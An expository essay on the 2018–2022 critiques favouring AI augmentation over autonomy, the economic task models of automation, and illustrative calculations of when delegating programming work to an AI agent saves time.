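# Agentic AI after 2022 as a test of the augmentation-versus-autonomy critiques

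## What the critics of autonomous AI argued, 2018–2022

Between 2018 and 2022, some computer scientists and economists argued that artificial intelligence (AI) should extend what people can do, and that the field had gone wrong by trying to build machines that act in people's place. Among them were Michael Jordan, a machine-learning researcher and statistician at Berkeley; the economists Daron Acemoglu, Pascual Restrepo, Erik Brynjolfsson and Glen Weyl; Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who writes for general readers; and Ben Shneiderman, who studies how people use computers. Some of them wrote together, but they had no common name or manifesto, and they disagreed more than their shared complaint suggests.

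Most commercial AI at the time recognised patterns and made predictions, for example to rank products, flag fraud or transcribe speech. Hardly any of it could carry a long piece of work from start to finish, so the critics were warning about a kind of machine that was barely on sale. From 2023 the industry moved from chat assistants to systems that take a goal, operate other software and work for long stretches with little supervision. These systems are now on sale, and companies hold logs of what users hand over to them. Researchers have also run experiments with and without their help, and several years of employment figures exist. This evidence makes it possible to check whether industry moved towards autonomy despite the critics, which of their predictions held, and whether the milder form, an assistant that works alongside a person, proved stable.

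### The terms, and one bug fixed twice

Automation is using AI to do a task that a person would otherwise do. Augmentation is using AI to extend what a person can do while that person stays engaged in the task. Both words describe how AI is used, so the same program can serve for either. Autonomy is how much a system decides and does between one human input and the next.

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of writing to produce text and code. An agent is a language model with tools and a goal, which acts in repeated steps until it finishes, it asks for help, or someone stops it. A copilot is an assistant that proposes small pieces of work, which a person accepts, edits or rejects one at a time.

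Suppose an online shop charges some customers a negative amount when they enter two discount codes. A programmer with a copilot reads the complaint, guesses that the fault is in the function that adds up the basket, and opens that file. As she types a condition, the copilot suggests the next three lines. She keeps two and rewrites the other, which rounds in the wrong place. She asks for a test, rejects the first suggestion, accepts the second and runs it. She makes perhaps thirty small decisions in all, and the copilot does nothing between them.

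With an agent, she pastes in the complaint and asks for a fix. The agent searches the code, writes a test that reproduces the negative total, and changes the function. It then runs all the tests, finds that the refund page no longer works, repairs it, and submits the changes with a summary. She makes two decisions: to ask for the fix, and to approve the changes after reading them. This is delegation, which means handing over a whole task and judging the result without steering each step.

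The finished code could be identical, but the number of chances she had to catch a mistake would differ, and so would her knowledge of her own shop afterwards. Human control, meaning a person's practical ability to direct, interrupt, correct and reverse what a system does, depends a good deal on what happens at the approval step. She keeps some of it if she reads the changes carefully and very little if she approves them unread, although the screen looks the same in both cases.

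### Imitating people as the wrong target

The earliest of the six critiques is Jordan's essay *Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*, published on Medium in 2018. Wright (2018) recommended it to computing researchers that May. Jordan divided the subject into human-imitative AI, intelligence augmentation and intelligent infrastructure. Human-imitative AI is the old project of putting something like human thought into a computer. Intelligence augmentation covers services such as search and translation, which extend a person's memory or ability to communicate. Intelligent infrastructure is the webs of data, computing and physical things that people live within, in areas such as medicine, transport and commerce. Jordan complained that public discussion treated the imitation of humans as the whole field, when success at it was neither necessary nor sufficient for the other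 two. For example, he argued that a city full of driverless cars has more in common with air traffic control than with a brain.

Conversable Economist's *Is AI Just Recycled Intelligence, Which Needs Economics to Help It Along?* (2019) reproduces at length the essay's main example, which does not involve AI. During a pregnancy in Jordan's family, an ultrasound showed white spots around the heart of the fetus, and a geneticist put the risk of Down syndrome at one in 20. A conclusive test carried a risk of about one in 300 of killing the fetus. Jordan traced the one in 20 figure to a decade-old British study, whose scanner had a few hundred fewer pixels per square inch than the one used for this ultrasound. The spots were probably noise. The geneticist replied that this explained why diagnoses had gone up when the new machine arrived. Jordan's lesson was that somebody had reused a statistic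 without considering its provenance or asking whether it still applied, and an AI that better imitated a doctor would not obviously have helped.

The *Harvard Data Science Review* reprinted the essay in its first issue, in 2019, with eleven comments, not all of them favourable to its scheme. The statistician David Donoho argued, in a passage that Conversable Economist quotes, that the decade's successes came from recording human decisions and replaying them. He called this "recycled intelligence" and said it was not augmentation, because it doesn't extend what people can do. This was awkward for Jordan, because the category he favoured could turn out to include a lot of imitation. Jordan liked the phrase but pointed out that AlphaGo, the program DeepMind built to play the board game Go, had learned by trial and error in a simulator, so recycling could not explain all the successes.

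Brendan McCord raised a more basic objection, asking what could guide researchers if not the brain. Grosz (2019), in *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan's article "Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet"*, endorsed the call for a proper engineering discipline but found that the article left out a lesson from history and a crucial part of the engineering challenge. The cognitive scientist Stephen Hanson also wrote a rebuttal, according to AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), and later continued the argument with Jordan on video.

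Jordan answered McCord by pointing to markets. He suggested that Martians looking for intelligence on Earth might give up on the brain as too complicated and notice that nearly every restaurant in a city has its ingredients every day, though no one person plans this. It results from many local decisions, each made with a small part of the information, and it has worked for thousands of years. He then described an app that recommends routes to the airport, which is harmless with few users but sends everyone down the same road when it has many. Predicting each driver's wishes better would not fix this, because how much of a hurry a driver is in changes by the day. Jordan proposed a market in which drivers could pay for a faster road or save their money for another time. The problem lies in how people and machines interact, so making any one machine more capable does not solve it. Jordan was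 still making this case in 2025, in a lecture that drew warm praise in *The Stat / Econ / Computer Science Interface* (2025).

Weyl and Lanier (2020), in *AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology*, took a harder line. They argued that "AI" names a way of talking that hides the people involved, not a particular technique. When others report that a machine has learned to see cats, they would say that many people supplied examples that defined, for the first time, what a cat looks like. They considered the replacement of most human judgement "a mirage". They answered the objection that AI had started to train itself without people by arguing that this works only for problems someone can define precisely, such as board games and some science and mathematics. Even there, they wrote, human teams with AI usually beat AI alone, though they gave no figures for this.

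Jordan, Acemoglu, Weyl and four others wrote *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021). They criticised what they called "actually existing AI", a programme they inferred from the mission statements of OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook's AI laboratory. They attributed three commitments to it: competition with humans, independence from human input and oversight, and the centralisation that results from pursuing the other two. They argued against the ideal of independence on the grounds that the capacity to solve problems belongs mainly to groups and cultures, and only secondarily to individuals. Anatomically modern humans made very slow technical progress until they had institutions of shared memory and communication.

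These critics also expected independent systems to be unusually prone to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once a system optimises for it. A system that must keep consulting people has fewer chances to go wrong in this way. The evidence from human evolution is suggestive, but it concerns how people became intelligent. It does not show whether a machine that has learned from the written record of human cooperation needs to keep cooperating.

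### Why markets might choose replacement anyway

If augmentation is so much better, firms ought to discover as much by themselves. The economists in the group had to explain why they might not. (The formal models behind their claims are a separate matter.)

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *The Wrong Kind of AI?*, described two centuries of economic history as a race between automation and the creation of new tasks. Automation takes tasks away from workers and raises output per worker by more than wages and employment, so labour's share of income falls. New tasks at which people are better than machines raise that share again. When machines took over farm work, clerical jobs and a range of specialised factory jobs appeared. Workers do badly when new tasks fail to appear, and worst when the automation is also "so-so", meaning just good enough for a firm to adopt but with too small a gain in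 productivity to create demand for labour elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo expected AI to produce a good deal of so-so automation, because it was moving into tasks such as recognising speech and images, which people already do well.

As an alternative, they proposed AI that gives people new work. For example, software could track how each pupil in a class responds to different kinds of teaching and recommend what to try next. Schools would then need more teachers to do the individual teaching. They doubted that jobs training and monitoring the machines would make up for the jobs lost, a concern that is relevant to programmers who now review the work of agents.

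"The Wrong Kind of AI?" gave several reasons why the market would not correct a bias towards automation. Researchers crowd into whichever approach is ahead. Tax systems subsidise machines and tax employment. Employers usually pay workers more than the social cost of their labour, so replacing a worker saves the firm more than it saves society. Acemoglu and Restrepo also thought that Silicon Valley's culture favours automation. Their own empirical evidence came from industrial robots. Places with more exposure to them, such as Detroit, had weaker growth in jobs and pay. But they stressed that robots do a few narrow tasks while AI is a platform with many uses, which limits what the robot evidence can show about AI. They acknowledged that they had no definitive evidence that money was going to the wrong kind of AI.

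*The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) argued that there is a limit to the value of automating existing work, but not to the value of inventing new things for people to do with machines. If Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek legend, had automated every job in Greece 3,500 years ago, productivity would have soared and the Greeks would have had all day free, but they would still have had clay pots, carts and no effective medicine. Most of what makes people better off today consists of goods that did not exist then, and 60 per cent of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

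The argument pairs automation with old tasks and augmentation with new ones, which leaves out the possibility that a machine might do something new without human help. Siddarth and colleagues held up AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a model. It works by itself on a task people were never good at, and so makes medical researchers more useful. It is autonomous in predicting protein shapes but augments people in the larger task of medical research. Whether the critics' dichotomy holds depends a lot on how large a piece of work one looks at, and Brynjolfsson conceded in a note that the line between complements and substitutes is clear in theory but trickier in practice.

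He agreed with Acemoglu and Restrepo about incentives but was more specific. Researchers like to copy human abilities because humans prove that the task can be done. Managers like to put machines into existing jobs because the savings are easy to measure. In 2021, American law taxed top labour incomes at 37 per cent and long-term capital gains at 20. If two firms each make a billion dollars, the one with a thousand employees generates far more tax than the one with none.

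### Control and automation on separate axes

Engineers had long put human control and automation at opposite ends of one scale, so that more automation meant less human control. The standard version is a list of ten levels that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. At the lowest level, the computer gives no help. Around the middle, it suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves. At the next level, it gives the person a limited time to object before acting. At the top, it decides everything and ignores the person.

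Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, thought the assumption that more automation means less human control had narrowed designers' imaginations for decades. He put automation and human control on separate axes, and developed this alternative in a 2022 book. A mousetrap is low on both. Playing the piano involves much control and little automation. An airbag is fully automated because nobody has time to intervene. A phone camera is high on both because it sets the focus and exposure automatically, but also lets the user preview the picture and touch the screen to focus on something else.

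His most detailed case is pain relief after surgery. A plain drip delivers a fixed dose. A more automated device would choose doses based on readings from body sensors, but no sensor measures how much pain the patient feels. A trigger in the patient's hand solves this problem, and a lock prevents a new dose for six to ten minutes. The design he favoured keeps the trigger and adds sensors and machine learning to work out a suitable dose. It also explains to the patient why there is a limit, and it includes a control centre where hospital staff monitor hundreds of devices and review the records after a failure.

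The same reasoning applies to the programmer and her discount codes. If the agent worries her, her only option on the single line is to move back down towards the copilot. On two axes, she can keep the agent and add a running display of its work, a way to interrupt it, and a way to undo its changes. These are close to Shneiderman's design rules, which include continuous display and rapid, reversible actions.

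He blamed bad outcomes on designs with high automation and too little control. The designers of the Boeing 737 MAX were so sure of its automatic flight software that they left it out of the pilots' manual, and pilots got no training in how to override it. He also claimed that well-made designs high on both axes would improve human performance and spread more widely for that reason. He supported this with examples, mostly mature machines such as cameras, lifts and dishwashers, whose users can express what they want with a button. He said that designs high on both axes were necessary for complex and poorly understood tasks, but he also placed them at the frontier of research. His examples therefore come from easier tasks than those for which the claim matters most. He acknowledged that nobody yet had objective measures of control or autonomy, which leaves room for long arguments about where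 a given product belongs on the chart.

### Who ends up with the power

Brynjolfsson's "trap" is political as much as economic. A worker whose knowledge is indispensable to a firm can ask for more pay and a say in decisions. Nobody can buy that knowledge outright while it is only in the worker's head, but once it is in a machine, someone can own it, copy it and gather it in one place. A government could still share out the proceeds, but the recipients would depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the machines and would have little to bargain with if it ran out. He compared this with free trade, whose winners did not compensate the losers as economists had promised.

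Siddarth and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by looking at engineering. They argued that a laboratory that measures success by how much a system does without people will tend to put more resources into the system and involve fewer people in building it. They cited the $1 billion that Microsoft had put into GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, through OpenAI, which had a staff of about 150, and compared the ratio of money to decision-makers with that of the Soviet planning agency. The historical comparison is rough, and they described it as an inference from their general knowledge. It also measures concentration inside the companies that build AI, not in the economy that uses it. A few firms could build all the models while millions of small businesses got most of the benefit.

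### Where the critics part company

The disagreement is sharpest over the lift. Shneiderman counts it among his examples of successful design because passengers press a button, see where the lift is, and arrive safely. He notes that it replaced the human operator, whose job Acemoglu and Restrepo would class as a task lost to a machine. A product could therefore give users everything Shneiderman asked for, including control, and still take work from employees, as the economists feared.

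The critics differed over how much replacement of people by machines to accept. Brynjolfsson wrote that both automation and augmentation bring large benefits, and wanted to remove the excess incentive for automation without slowing technology down. Siddarth and colleagues accepted automating things that machines do better than people, but objected to making automation the goal.

The critics also differed over whether machines could replace people. If replacement is an illusion, as Weyl and Lanier held, it is hard to see how it could also ruin workers. So-so automation could explain this, since a machine can do a job worse than a person and still be cheap enough to replace them. But Brynjolfsson did not rely on that argument. He expected machines to become much more powerful within the decade, and he was worried about their success.

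### Seven predictions

These texts mix forecasts, causal claims and advice. The advice included evening out the taxes on labour and capital and spreading research money over many approaches, and it is not refuted if nobody follows it. A rush into autonomous agents would even count in favour of the economists as forecasters, because they said that uncorrected incentives favoured replacing workers. A causal claim such as "substitution weakens workers" can be proved wrong only where substitution has taken place, so a year with little substitution and few job losses does not count against it. Seven of the claims are definite enough to test.

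The prediction about *direction* is that uncorrected incentives favour autonomous systems that replace human work. It rests on Brynjolfsson's claim that incentives for automation are excessive, the market failures that Acemoglu and Restrepo describe, and the commitment to autonomy that Siddarth and colleagues found in the leading laboratories. None of these critics gave a date or described a language-model agent. If the industry settled on copilots while taxes and incentives stayed the same, that would count against the prediction.

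On *value*, Brynjolfsson argued, using the story of Daedalus, that augmentation creates more than imitation does. His claim was about the whole economy over a long time. Weyl and Lanier made the much narrower claim that a person with AI outperforms AI alone. An experiment can test that claim directly, but it would be unfair to judge Brynjolfsson by the result.

The critics did not share one view of *feasibility*. Jordan held that human-like general AI was very far off and should not be the main goal. Weyl and Lanier thought that replacing most human judgement was an illusory prospect, citing estimates that one human mind has more computing capacity than all the world's computers put together. Brynjolfsson made the weaker claim that whole jobs are very hard to automate. He and his colleagues had studied 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. Systems that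 handle most intellectual work would refute the strong version of the feasibility argument. Benchmarks will not settle Jordan's judgement about what matters most, because it depends partly on values.

Shneiderman's *control* prediction is that high automation and high human control can coexist, and that good designs combining them are safer and more widely adopted. He made exceptions for devices that must act at once, such as airbags and pacemakers. One product can show that coexistence is possible, but showing that the combination is safer and more widely adopted requires a comparison with products that lack it. Widespread adoption of systems that users cannot steer would count against his prediction.

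On labour, the critics predicted that substitution would weaken workers' pay and bargaining power. Acemoglu and Restrepo argued that automation always lowers labour's share of income and may also lower overall demand for labour. Rising employment is therefore compatible with their view, but a rising labour share in heavily automated industries would not be.

Siddarth and colleagues made the *concentration* argument most plainly, writing that pursuing autonomy from humans concentrates power over capital "in the hands of a very few". Their claim is that autonomy as a goal makes concentration worse. Counting large AI companies is not enough to test this, because expensive computing would favour big firms whatever they chose to build.

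The *systems* prediction is that intelligence is social, so the hard problems lie in networks of people and machines. As stated, the claim that intelligence is social is close to a definition, so events cannot contradict it. Jordan's airport app illustrates the testable part: systems that each work well alone should produce failures when many of them interact, and making each one more capable should not be enough to remove those failures.

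### What it would mean for augmentation to be stable

When Siddarth and colleagues surveyed alternatives in 2021, they described GitHub Copilot, then a new tool that suggested code to programmers, as a partial alternative. They grouped it with work that still copies human skills but gives up on making the machine independent.

Augmentation could persist as a product form, with people continuing to use tools that offer small suggestions to accept or refuse. It could persist as a share of use, with people staying engaged in the task in a fair proportion of everything they do with AI, whatever the product looks like. Or it could persist in the sense that people still add something, so that a person and an AI together do better than the AI alone. Human-AI complementarity, a stricter term, requires that they also do better than the person alone.

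These need not change together. Suggestions in grey type could disappear while programmers still collaborate with agents by steering them closely all day. Collaborative use could grow in absolute terms but fall as a share of all use, because people delegate many small jobs they never bothered with before. A firm could also keep a person at the approval step for years, for legal reasons or out of habit, after that person had stopped improving the result, and the logs would still record collaboration. But Brynjolfsson's case for augmentation was that workers keep their bargaining power while they are indispensable, and an employer who found that the approvals added nothing would have little reason to keep paying for them.

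## Economic theory: why firms might choose autonomy or augmentation

An employer deciding whether to keep paying people to approve an AI agent's actions is comparing two ways of doing a task. Economists have a model of that comparison, and most of the critics' predictions about labour come from it.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) treated production as a set of tasks. In an online shop, these might include photographing stock, answering complaints and checking refunds. Each task can be done by people or by capital (machines and software), and firms use whichever is cheaper. Since a job consists of several tasks, a machine can take over some of them and leave the rest.

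When a machine takes over a task, the people who did it lose that work (the displacement effect). The product also becomes cheaper to make, so customers buy more of it or spend the savings elsewhere, and demand rises for the tasks that people still do (the productivity effect). Total demand for labour rises or falls depending on which effect is larger.

Automation that lowers labour's share of an industry's income can still raise total wages if the productivity effect is large enough. Suppose an industry produces $100 million of value a year and pays its workers $70 million of it, and automation then cuts their share to 60 per cent. The industry must produce about $117 million of value a year for its workers together to earn as much as before. If automation raises output by only 2 per cent, the wage bill falls to about $61 million. If it raises output by 25 per cent, the wage bill rises to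 $75 million.

Acemoglu and Restrepo worried about so-so automation because a machine that is only slightly cheaper than workers displaces as much paid work as a much cheaper machine, but saves far less. If a task costs a firm $100 in wages, a machine that does it for $95 displaces all $100 of paid work and saves $5. A machine that does it for $20 displaces the same amount of work but saves $80, which someone will spend on something else.

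The model's third force is the reinstatement effect, the creation of new tasks that offset automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo applied the model to American industries and attributed three decades of slower employment growth to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker reinstatement, and slower productivity growth.

Acemoglu still reasons in this way about AI. In an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, he estimated that firms could profitably automate only about 5 per cent of tasks in the near term. He expected this to raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by roughly 0.55 per cent over a decade. He thought really large gains would require something close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he did not expect soon. His low estimate therefore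 depends on a judgement about what AI can do, which cannot be derived from the task model. If AI turns out to be much better than he expects, so-so automation becomes less of a worry, but AI will also displace people from many more tasks.

### Private savings and social costs

A firm in this model considers only its own costs, which Brynjolfsson argued are a misleading guide. When a worker loses a job, some of the damage falls on family and neighbours, through drinking, crime or opioid addiction, and the firm pays for none of it. The standard theorem that markets use resources efficiently covers neither these spillovers nor innovations that change what an economy can produce.

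Taxes add to the problem by favouring capital over labour. The United States set equal top rates on labour and capital income in 1986, but later changes led to the gap Brynjolfsson criticised, with top rates of 37 per cent on labour and 20 per cent on capital. The owner of an asset can also defer tax on its gain until selling it, and an heir avoids tax on that gain entirely. Suppose that the $100 the firm pays for its task includes $10 of payroll tax. A $95 machine would save the firm $5, even though it wastes resources by replacing labour that costs only $90 before tax.

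The managers Brynjolfsson describes have reasons to seek such savings besides the ease of measuring them. Labour is the largest item in almost every company's budget. Managers can cut costs with cooperation from inside the firm alone, but they need customers to sell something new. Investors also like businesses that can grow without hiring.

Augmentation also requires spending on training. Brynjolfsson estimated that a company may need to spend nine dollars on skills and other intangible human capital for every dollar it spends on machine learning. Unlike a machine, a trained worker can leave and take that knowledge to a competitor, so the firm that paid for the training may get back only a fraction of the benefit.

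Brynjolfsson's point about bargaining power, based on the economics of incomplete contracts, also implies that a firm can profit by making its workers replaceable even if it produces no more than before. He did not estimate how much excess automation these incentives cause. In one of his examples, market incentives led to the better outcome without any correction. Jeff Bezos could have put robot cashiers into ordinary bookshops, but Amazon reinvented the bookshop and made far more money.

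### The cost of waiting for a person

The writer Gwern Branwen argued more simply that AI would move to autonomy because buyers want it. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) responded to a safety proposal by Holden Karnofsky, then a charity evaluator, who had suggested that even very advanced AI could remain a tool. A tool would calculate the best action and display it, as Google Maps displays a route, and a person would decide what to do, whereas an agent would take the action itself. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always separate calculating from acting and leave the acting to people.

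Gwern replied that competition would push firms to remove the person. The argument uses Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that the part of a process nobody speeds up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a share-trading system takes over each decision, improving the program can at most double the system's speed. As the program improves, the firm gains more by removing the overseer, and it may even accept a system that is worse in other respects. Similarly, if the online shop programmer's agent takes ten minutes to write a fix and she takes ten to approve it, each fix would still take ten minutes even if the agent wrote it instantly.

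Chess offers the best evidence for this. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. According to Gwern, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s the program did most of the playing, but a person skilled at choosing among its suggestions still won many more games. From about 2007, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. People now mostly prepare openings for the program. Weyl and Lanier's claim that human teams with AI usually beat AI alone was true of chess for some years but no longer is. Most office work lacks the fixed rules and undisputed results of chess, so the same change could take much longer there, or stall.

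Gwern also argued in the essay that a system that can act will become more intelligent, because it can choose which data to collect, how long to think about a problem and which experiments to run. DeepMind's AlphaGo started by predicting the moves of human players and became superhuman only after playing against itself. An agent can also decline to act, so in principle it can do anything a tool can, provided it learns when to hold back. Language models fit the argument about learning less well, since they got much of their ability from predicting a fixed collection of text. Gwern later added that GPT-3 could imitate agents after only this kind of training. That makes it harder to keep a tool from acting like an agent, but weakens the claim that intelligence has to come from acting.

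Gwern accepted that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing together could slow or stop the adoption of agents. Otherwise, Gwern expected agents to win unless they were considerably worse. The economists also expected a move toward autonomy, but they would expect equal taxes and better-aligned incentives to change that. Gwern's argument implies that such reforms would have little effect, because people want the result more than advice on how to get it, as a traveller wants to arrive more than to have good directions. If a country removed the tax advantage of machines and its firms still delegated just as much, that would be evidence for Gwern's explanation.

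### One worker's automation, another's opening

Whether automation hurts workers may depend on which workers used to do the task. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, replied to Brynjolfsson with the example of London taxi drivers, who spend three or four years memorising the city's streets for a test called the Knowledge. Digital maps automated that skill and pushed down drivers' pay, but they also let almost anyone with a car do the work. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and more than ten times as many people were driving for Uber alone when Agrawal and his colleagues wrote.

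In a small model adapted from one of Acemoglu's, making a product requires two tasks. Only skilled workers can do the first well, but anyone can do the second. Splitting the tasks between people wastes effort, so firms hire only skilled workers to do both, and everyone else works elsewhere for a lower wage. The model then introduces an AI that learns to do the first task.

Suppose that only one of ten workers is skilled. The skilled worker makes one unit of the product in two hours and can earn up to one unit for it, while the other nine earn 0.6 each elsewhere. With the AI, all ten can spend both hours on the second task. That would yield two units each, but splitting the job wastes a quarter of this, and the AI costs 40 per cent of what remains, which leaves each worker with 0.9. The nine unskilled workers each gain 0.3, and the skilled worker loses at most 0.1. If all ten had been skilled,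 as in Acemoglu's version, the same AI would have cut each worker's maximum earnings from 1 to 0.9.

The model treats the switch to AI as all or nothing and assumes that workers collect the gain. If the seller of the AI could charge 60 per cent instead of 40, the nine would be back at 0.6. Agrawal and colleagues called this an open question and said they had shown only that their argument was plausible. They also cited personal computers and the internet as examples of the reverse. These technologies gave people new abilities, as supporters of augmentation want, but most of the benefit went to the well educated while middle-income jobs disappeared.

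Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) calculated in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* that American taxi drivers and chauffeurs earned 67 per cent of the average income in 2000 and 55 per cent in 2018. Driverless taxis are now taking over the driving as well. Something similar happened to British weavers, who gained work when spinning machines made yarn cheap. Factories then took over the weaving too, and weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds. The Turing Transformation lasts only while people still have a second task to do, and an agent that does a whole job takes over both tasks at once.

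### Whether anyone can steer it

Acemoglu and Johnson's *Power and Progress* (2023) used this kind of economics to support a political programme. They argued that companies and other powerful actors choose the direction of technology, and that societies can push them towards machines that create work. The economics blogger Noah Smith, reviewing the book on Noahpinion nine months later, agreed that societies choose how to use an invention, but doubted that inventors can choose between automating work and creating new tasks. He found no case in the book of a government or union pushing a company towards a different invention for the sake of workers.

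Smith also thought the historical argument was circular. Acemoglu and Johnson inferred from stagnant wages that machines had replaced people, and from rising wages that machines had given people new things to do. They counted the telegraph as good for workers because it needed operators, but it also replaced messengers, and they had not shown which effect was larger.

Smith's practical objection was that nobody can predict these effects. Some experts expected AI to replace radiologists, but demand for them rose. Acemoglu and Restrepo had found that industrial robots reduced employment and pay, while Smith listed studies of companies in Canada, Spain and Japan in which those that adopted robots employed more people. Both findings could be right, since a company with robots may take business from rivals that then lay people off. But if economists cannot settle the effect of robots that factories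 have used for decades, officials will struggle to classify technologies that do not exist yet. Smith preferred wage subsidies, paid for by a tax on capital income, and stronger collective bargaining. A wage subsidy rewards a firm for finding any good use for labour, so officials do not have to guess which inventions will provide one. Brynjolfsson had already conceded that officials could not sort technologies in advance, and had also asked for broad incentives, so he and Smith are closer on policy than the argument over the book suggests.

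Joshua Gans, one of the three economists behind *The Turing Transformation*, objected to a different part of the book. In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?* (2023), he accepted that the direction of technology is a choice but denied that AI would be so-so. He argued that companies have to reorganise to get much out of AI, which is difficult, so they would do it only where the gain was large. His leading example was the extra output of programmers who use GitHub Copilot. This supports his claim about productivity, but Copilot in 2023 assisted programmers rather than replacing them, so it is weak evidence about the automation that worried Acemoglu and Johnson.

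In 2026, Acemoglu and colleagues called for more pro-worker technology, which they defined as technology that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They sorted inventions by their effect on workers, using an electrician for most of their examples. A faster cable stripper, which could count as improving either the worker or the machine, lets the electrician finish sooner but may lower the price of the work, so its effect on pay is uncertain. A robot that lays cable makes the electrician's knowledge obsolete. Fibre optics and automatic lighting create work that needs new knowledge. The last category is tools that let less expert people do an expert's task. In medicine, for example, a clip-on sensor lets a technician measure blood oxygen without a laboratory, which helps the technician but may hurt the people who used to do the test.

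Under this scheme, only the creation of new tasks counts as clearly pro-worker. A copilot that helps a programmer type faster does not qualify, although most people would call it augmentation. Keeping a person involved is not enough either. One hypothetical tool guides "any kid with a screwdriver" through the repair of an aircraft. A person still does the repair, but the airline no longer has a reason to pay a trained mechanic's wage. A second tool would help a trained mechanic diagnose rare faults, and a third would teach mechanics to service spacecraft, a skill hardly anyone has yet.

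Acemoglu and colleagues offered several reasons why the market supplies too few pro-worker tools. Some workers earn more than they could get elsewhere because the firm depends on them. Managers may buy machines to recover that premium for shareholders, even if the machines lower total output. AI developers build what their existing customers buy, and much of the field regards AGI as its highest goal. Acemoglu and colleagues admitted that there are no authoritative estimates of how investment is split between automation and pro-worker tools, so their claim that pro-worker tools get too little rests on anecdote.

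They argue that the state can steer technology because it is already a very large customer. Public insurance paid $2.1 trillion of the $4.9 trillion that the United States spent on health care in 2023, and public money covers 92 per cent of spending on schools. Government could use this buying power to ask for tools that support nurses and teachers. They cite a 2009 law that used payments and penalties to take electronic health records from about 10 per cent of hospitals to nearly all in less than a decade. This is closer to what Smith had asked for than anything he found in the book, though the law spread an existing technology and did not redirect invention. Their nine proposals also include equal taxes on labour and capital, antitrust enforcement and legal protection for workers whose expertise trains the machines.

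One of Acemoglu and colleagues' own cases shows how hard such buying would be. Empowerment Companion is an AI assistant that prompts cleaners, many of them with disabilities, through their work orders and checks the results by camera. Amazon's Flex app directs delivery drivers and can dismiss them. Acemoglu and colleagues guessed that the two use much the same technology and differ in what each employer wants from it. They could not say whether employers would end up using Empowerment Companion the way Amazon uses Flex. A subsidy meant for tools like Empowerment Companion might therefore fund tools that are used like Flex.

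Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai* (2026), thought the definition of pro-worker AI contained a paradox. Expertise earns a premium because it is scarce, and a tool that gives it to more people makes it less scarce. Schools do the same, yet universal literacy isn't considered anti-worker. He wanted Acemoglu and colleagues to identify what the market fails to price, as it fails to price pollution from fossil fuels. He found most of their policies unobjectionable but could not connect them to any such failure. The best candidate is probably the premium that managers want to recover. If that is the failure, firms should automate well-paid tasks even where a machine saves little, which can be tested. Acemoglu and colleagues cited evidence that firms do aim automation at such tasks.

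### When delegation pays: an illustration

Acemoglu and colleagues also thought that collaboration would often be the better choice on its merits. They argued that an automation tool must be nearly flawless to be useful, because nobody would tolerate a spreadsheet with made-up values, but that a tool for an expert can be much less reliable. A stethoscope, for example, helps a doctor make a better diagnosis even though it cannot provide one by itself. They are right about spreadsheets, but their point depends on people not checking the arithmetic. An agent that fails often can still be useful if its work is quick to check.

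Here is an invented example. A task takes a programmer *h* = 60 minutes by hand and *a* = 40 minutes with a copilot. She could instead give it to an agent, which succeeds with probability *p*, and spend *v* = 10 minutes checking the result. If the agent has failed, she notices, throws the work away and does the task by hand. Ignoring the price of the agent, her expected time is *v* + (1 − *p*)*h*. Delegation beats the copilot when

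*v* + (1 − *p*)*h* < *a*, which is the same as *p* > 1 − (*a* − *v*)/*h*.

With these numbers, the agent has to succeed more than 50 per cent of the time to save her time. If checking takes 25 minutes, the threshold rises to 75 per cent, and if it takes 40 minutes, even a perfect agent saves her no time. If she falls back on the copilot after a failure instead of working by hand, the thresholds for the two shorter checks drop to 25 and 62.5 per cent.

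They all assume that she catches every failure. Suppose instead that she misses one failure in five, and that each missed failure takes ten hours to fix later. A failure she catches takes an hour to rework, so the average is 168 minutes per failure. The table gives the success rate the agent needs before delegation saves time.

| Time to check | She catches every failure | She misses one in five, at 10 hours each | She misses one in five, at 100 hours each |
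|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 50% | 82% | 98% |
| 25 minutes | 75% | 91% | 99% |

In the right-hand column, Acemoglu and colleagues are correct, and only a nearly flawless agent is good enough. The comparison is slightly biased against the agent, because people also miss errors when they work with a copilot. If 2 per cent of her copilot work contained a ten-hour mistake, the 82 per cent figure would drop to 75 per cent.

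She also chooses how carefully to check. Suppose a 25-minute check catches every failure, while a 10-minute check misses one in five, and each missed failure loses her ten hours. The careful check saves her time overall until the agent succeeds about 86 per cent of the time. Above that rate, the quick check saves more time, even though some bad work gets through. Gwern expected people to check a trusted system less, and in this example they would be right to, if only their own time counts. People may therefore exercise less control over reliable agents than over unreliable ones, without anyone having decided to give it up.

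Whoever checks the agent's work may not bear the harm from its mistakes. If the shop's customers lose the ten hours, the shop loses nothing when the quick check misses a failure. Its threshold with that check then falls to about 38 per cent, so it would delegate to an agent that fails most of the time. Brynjolfsson described this kind of spillover. Making the shop liable for the damage would correct it without anyone having to decide which technologies are good for workers.

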